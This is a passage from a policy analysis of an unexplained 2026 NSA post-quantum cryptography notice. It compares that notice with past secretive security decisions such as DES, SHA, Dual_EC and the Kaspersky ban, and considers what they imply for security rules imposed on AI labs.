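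The unexplained warning was also confused with a different discovery. On 30 November Anthropic had published research on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. *Days after Anthropic's cryptography breakthrough* (Shao, 2026) quotes a cryptographer who said that using the method in a real attack would take a computer "much larger than the observable universe". Otto nevertheless linked the NSA's notice to this research, while Matishak and Martin (2026) wrote in *Feds* that it was unclear whether the two were connected. On 3 December NIST (2026) expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards after assessing the research Anthropic had reported, but it did not mention the private disclosures, so the question remained open. Anthropic and OpenAI ruled out a connection on 5 December. Until then, a reasonable reader could have thought for three days that the NSA was hurrying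 people to adopt standards that AI had just weakened.

People who had received private briefings made the confusion worse. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" and that it was "a big deal". Tangermann (2026), in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, reports that he also told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was compromised. But Matishak and Martin noted that the NSA's own guidance suggested larger RSA keys as a stopgap. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, reports that Prince then retreated to telling people to follow the NSA guidelines, which Shostack did not find very clear either. Rob Joyce, who had released the 2017 charter for decisions about software flaws, thought people were reading too much into the notice.

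R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) argues that the secret hardly matters, because the steps are the same whatever the companies disclosed. That is true of the order in which an operator should take the steps, but less so of how much to spend on taking them quickly. The institute also warns that trying to finish immediately would cause outages, that some steps have to wait for others, and that only 16 post-quantum products had the necessary federal certification in September. To decide whether to risk an outage, an operator needs to know roughly how much damage an attack would do and when it might come, and the notice includes neither.

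An AI lab also can't judge how urgently to replace its encryption without knowing when adversaries could break it. The NSA warned that adversaries are already recording encrypted data to decrypt later, and that could include model weights sent between two data centres. If decryption is ten years away, the stolen model will be long out of date by then, but if it is six months away, the lab should perhaps stop sending weights over those links until it has replaced the encryption.

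Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA had known about the weakness in the 256-bit curves for years, partly because it left them off its approved list in 2015. That is speculation, and a wish for a larger safety margin would explain the omission just as well. If Wang is right, the NSA moved the government's own secrets to stronger curves and left everyone else on the weaker ones for eleven years.

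### Why people complied without a reason

| Case | Who had to comply | What officials kept back | When outsiders learned or guessed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES | Federal agencies | The reason for the S-boxes | 13 years after the standard |
| SHA | Federal agencies | The flaw | Probably three years after the correction |
| Dual_EC | Companies that chose to use it | The origin of the constants | The danger after a year, the NSA's apparent role after seven |
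| Kaspersky | Civilian federal agencies | Intelligence, reportedly from Israel | 27 days after the order |
| Post-quantum notice | Owners and vendors of national security systems | Which algorithms are weak, and how weak | Experts were guessing the same day |

People followed unexplained rules most readily when the change took little work. Correcting SHA took one extra operation, and replacing an antivirus program is routine. The Kaspersky case also shows that it helps to give a public reason that is sufficient by itself. An agency head who had never heard of the Israeli operation could see why a Russian company's software shouldn't be reading government files.

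The quick response to the post-quantum notice is weaker evidence than it looks. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that Google and Mozilla, which make web browsers, brought forward their own plans. But Anthropic and OpenAI had found the weaknesses themselves, and Cloudflare had received a briefing. A small AI lab with neither advantage has to decide whether to follow better-informed companies. Following them is often sensible, though the lab will be copying a schedule that bigger companies drew up for their own systems.

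### When secrecy gained time, and when it cost trust

Secrecy about SHA gave defenders time to switch to a replacement, which was available from the first day. The 13 years of silence about DES mostly helped the NSA's codebreakers. DES users were already protected, while people who designed other ciphers in those years kept making a mistake that the NSA knew how to exploit.

The time gained in 2026 may be short. Geo News reports that Anthropic paused its cryptography research in October at the NSA's request, so it had probably found the weakness by then. Some estimates put Chinese models 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, a Chinese lab could find the same weakness around January 2027, months before Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their own encryption. This estimate is rough, because the gap in this branch of mathematics may differ from the general one.

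Secrecy damaged trust most with Dual_EC, where the hidden facts were about the product officials were recommending. One way to tell such cases apart is to ask what users would have done if they had known the reason. Users who knew about the flaw in SHA would have switched faster. Knowing why IBM had chosen its S-boxes would have made users trust DES more, but knowing that the NSA wanted a key of only 48 bits would have made them trust it less. Nobody who knew that the NSA might be able to predict Dual_EC's output would have installed it. Officials writing a baseline for AI labs could apply the same test to each measure and drop any that a lab would refuse if it knew the full reason.

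An agency that fails this test once is trusted less in later cases. When the NSA issued its notice in 2026, Soghoian called it "a generally mistrusted agency", even while crediting it with the most useful technical information anyone had published. These five cases may make secrecy look more dangerous, or more useful, than it usually is, because they became famous. An unexplained rule that worked or wasted money without attracting attention would leave little to study.

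### How far the cases apply to AI labs

DES, SHA and Dual_EC were public algorithms, so outside researchers could attack them for as long as they liked. They learned that the DES S-boxes were sound, that the first SHA was weak and that Dual_EC could hide a trapdoor. Most of a baseline for AI labs would concern staff, buildings and networks. Researchers can't test from outside whether a lab should vet its maintenance technicians, so a mistaken or self-serving rule might survive longer than Dual_EC did.

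The government's authority in these cases also doesn't extend easily to AI labs. Homeland Security could order federal agencies to remove Kaspersky software because the agencies were part of the government, and the NSA sets the requirements for national security systems. Neither could impose the same rules on an AI lab. The Commerce Department's 2024 ban on Kaspersky is more relevant because it also covered sales to private customers. A similar ban could keep a hostile country's firewalls out of American labs, but it couldn't require a lab to separate its networks or to limit who can copy its model weights.

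An encryption standard also goes to so many users that it reveals little about whom officials are worried about, whereas a rule for a handful of AI labs reveals more. But officials can brief a few companies in private, which they could not have done for every user of DES. Prince's posts suggest that a briefed executive may not keep the secret for long if he feels that the public needs to know.

The biggest difference may be that AI labs can now find the kind of secret that the NSA once had almost to itself. A lab that doubts an unexplained encryption rule could ask its own models to look for the reason. The NSA is considering rules that would make this harder. According to Geo News, the rules include security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limits on what commercial users can ask models to do, and a "first look" for the NSA at any significant findings. Reuters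 could not determine whether the proposals would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has defended the government's right to decide how such work happens and "who sees what when". Some delay in publishing attacks is reasonable, but clearances would shut out many of the people best able to check the NSA's advice. A Reuters source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work once it became classified.

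Anthropic's lattice research offers a less restrictive model. The company gave its results to several outside cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publishing them. Those cryptographers later joined the Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose 21 members include people who design ciphers and people who break them. When the research came out, the group could tell the public that the attack's mathematics was real but it posed no practical threat. Officials could let a similar group examine the secret weaknesses and publish only its opinion on how urgently people need to act. Soghoian wants the government to go further. It would brief cryptographers and let them talk, and NIST would speak for it instead of the NSA.
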